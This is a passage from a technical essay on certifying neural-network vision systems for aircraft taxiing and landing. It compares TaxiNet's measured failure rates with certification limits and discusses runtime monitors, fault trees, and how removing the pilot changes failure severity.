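EASA's demand for explainability covers what users, companies and authorities need to know about a system's purpose, limits and outputs. For engineers, the most useful explanations of TaxiNet come from experiments that changed one thing at a time. By switching off shadows in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues showed why the aircraft went off course on clear afternoons. A developer could respond by adding training images or limiting operating hours. Prophecy's rules about neurons are less helpful because an engineer cannot work out what to fix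 from a threshold on a neuron's output.

Pilots need an explanation they can check at a glance. Daedalean's display draws the estimated runway edges over the camera picture. If the lines match the runway and the database is correct, the calculated position is correct, however the networks arrived at it. TaxiNet outputs two numbers that a pilot can't easily compare with the view outside. But ordinary geometry could turn them into a line on the camera picture, showing where the centerline should be if the estimates are correct.

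### From whole percents to one in 10 million

The last demand concerns the safety of the whole system. The TaxiNet studies go further than the Daedalean project in one way, because their proofs cover the effects of errors around the closed loop. Daedalean's system advised a pilot, so its estimates did not steer the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues start from the requirement to stay on the taxiway and derive a requirement for the network's estimates, which they call the weakest assumption. This restores one of the links that training breaks, but the link from the requirement for the estimates to the network's weights is still missing.

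The measured failure rates are far above the limits in the first table. Fremont and colleagues' best retrained network left the runway in 0.5 percent of 30-second runs, or 0.6 times per hour of taxiing. If each flight hour includes five minutes of taxiing, that is 0.05 failures per flight hour, which is 5,000 times the limit for a major failure and 500,000 times the limit for a hazardous one. Normal taxiing should produce fewer failures than these difficult test runs, but even a rate 100 times lower would be 50 times the limit for a major failure.

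The severity of a failure depends on what lies beside the pavement. An aircraft that rolls onto grass at 5 m/s may only be damaged, while one that strays onto an active runway could cause a catastrophe.

A monitor could close the gap if it failed independently of the network. At 0.05 network failures per flight hour, it would have to miss no more than two failures in 10,000 to meet the limit for a major failure, or two in a million for a hazardous one. The image classifier of Gupta and colleagues missed at least 2.6 percent of dangerous images, and its misses can share a cause with the network's failures. The satellite monitor in Cofer's design is more promising because it doesn't use the camera, but its miss rate is unknown.

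A proof does not give a failure rate. If the aircraft is safe for every image the generator can produce, the remaining risk is that the camera records some other image that leads to a failure. To compare the result with a limit per flight hour, somebody would have to estimate how often that happens. The proofs also leave out broken cameras, computer faults and wrong data from other systems. Engineers normally cover these with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause a given failure. Balduzzi and colleagues drew two fault trees for failures they had seen in flight, and one includes the incorrect runway width.

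### With and without a pilot

Removing the pilot changes the severity of the same fault. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the failures of their landing system for both cases:

| Failure | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, and the system detects it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, and the system detects it | Minor | Minor |
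| Guidance wrong, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The guidance and the monitoring both need assurance level C with a pilot and level A without one. Under the airliner limits, undetected wrong guidance would have to be 10,000 times rarer without a pilot than with one.

The ratings assume that the pilot can see the runway in daylight and will notice the mistake. Taxiing gives the pilot some time to notice it. An aircraft on the centerline that turns 10 degrees outward at 5 m/s takes about 11 seconds to reach an edge 10 m away. If it can brake at 1 m/s², the pilot has about nine seconds to react. This is enough for a pilot who is watching, but people tend to watch less closely when a system nearly always works. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Boeing's auto taxi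 tests in 2025 had pilots on board, so they don't show how the system would perform without them.

Without a pilot, the monitor and the fallback have to do the pilot's job, and the more severe a failure would be, the stronger the evidence they need. This favours monitors made of conventional software, such as the part of Cofer's design that decides when to slow down or halt. A learned detector raises the same certification problem as the network it checks, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements either.

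*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by researchers from Stanford and an Airbus company, offers a conventional check on a network's output. It adapts a method that satellite receivers use to reject faulty signals. The network locates known points on the runway, such as its four corners, and predicts an uncertainty for each coordinate. Ordinary code finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the points best, then calculates where the points should appear from there. If *r* is the remaining mismatch in a coordinate and *σ* its predicted uncertainty, the check is based on

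$$s = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

A large *s* means the points do not form a runway of the known shape, and the system rejects the estimate. This can catch mistakes the network makes with high confidence. The check is possible because four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two extra coordinates for checking.

TaxiNet outputs two numbers for two unknowns, which leaves no redundant output to check them against. A new version could locate several points along the centerline and the runway's edges, and ordinary code could check whether their positions are consistent. The check would still miss a mistake that keeps the points consistent, such as following a line of the same shape on a parallel taxiway, though a satellite position could catch that particular mistake.

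The FAA suggests that level D, rather than the strictest level, may be enough for some small drones, even for systems whose failure could cause a loss of control, because a crash would put fewer people at risk. It recommends gaining experience with these aircraft first. A small unmanned aircraft taxiing at an airfield with no passenger traffic would therefore be a more realistic first use for a system like TaxiNet than an airliner.
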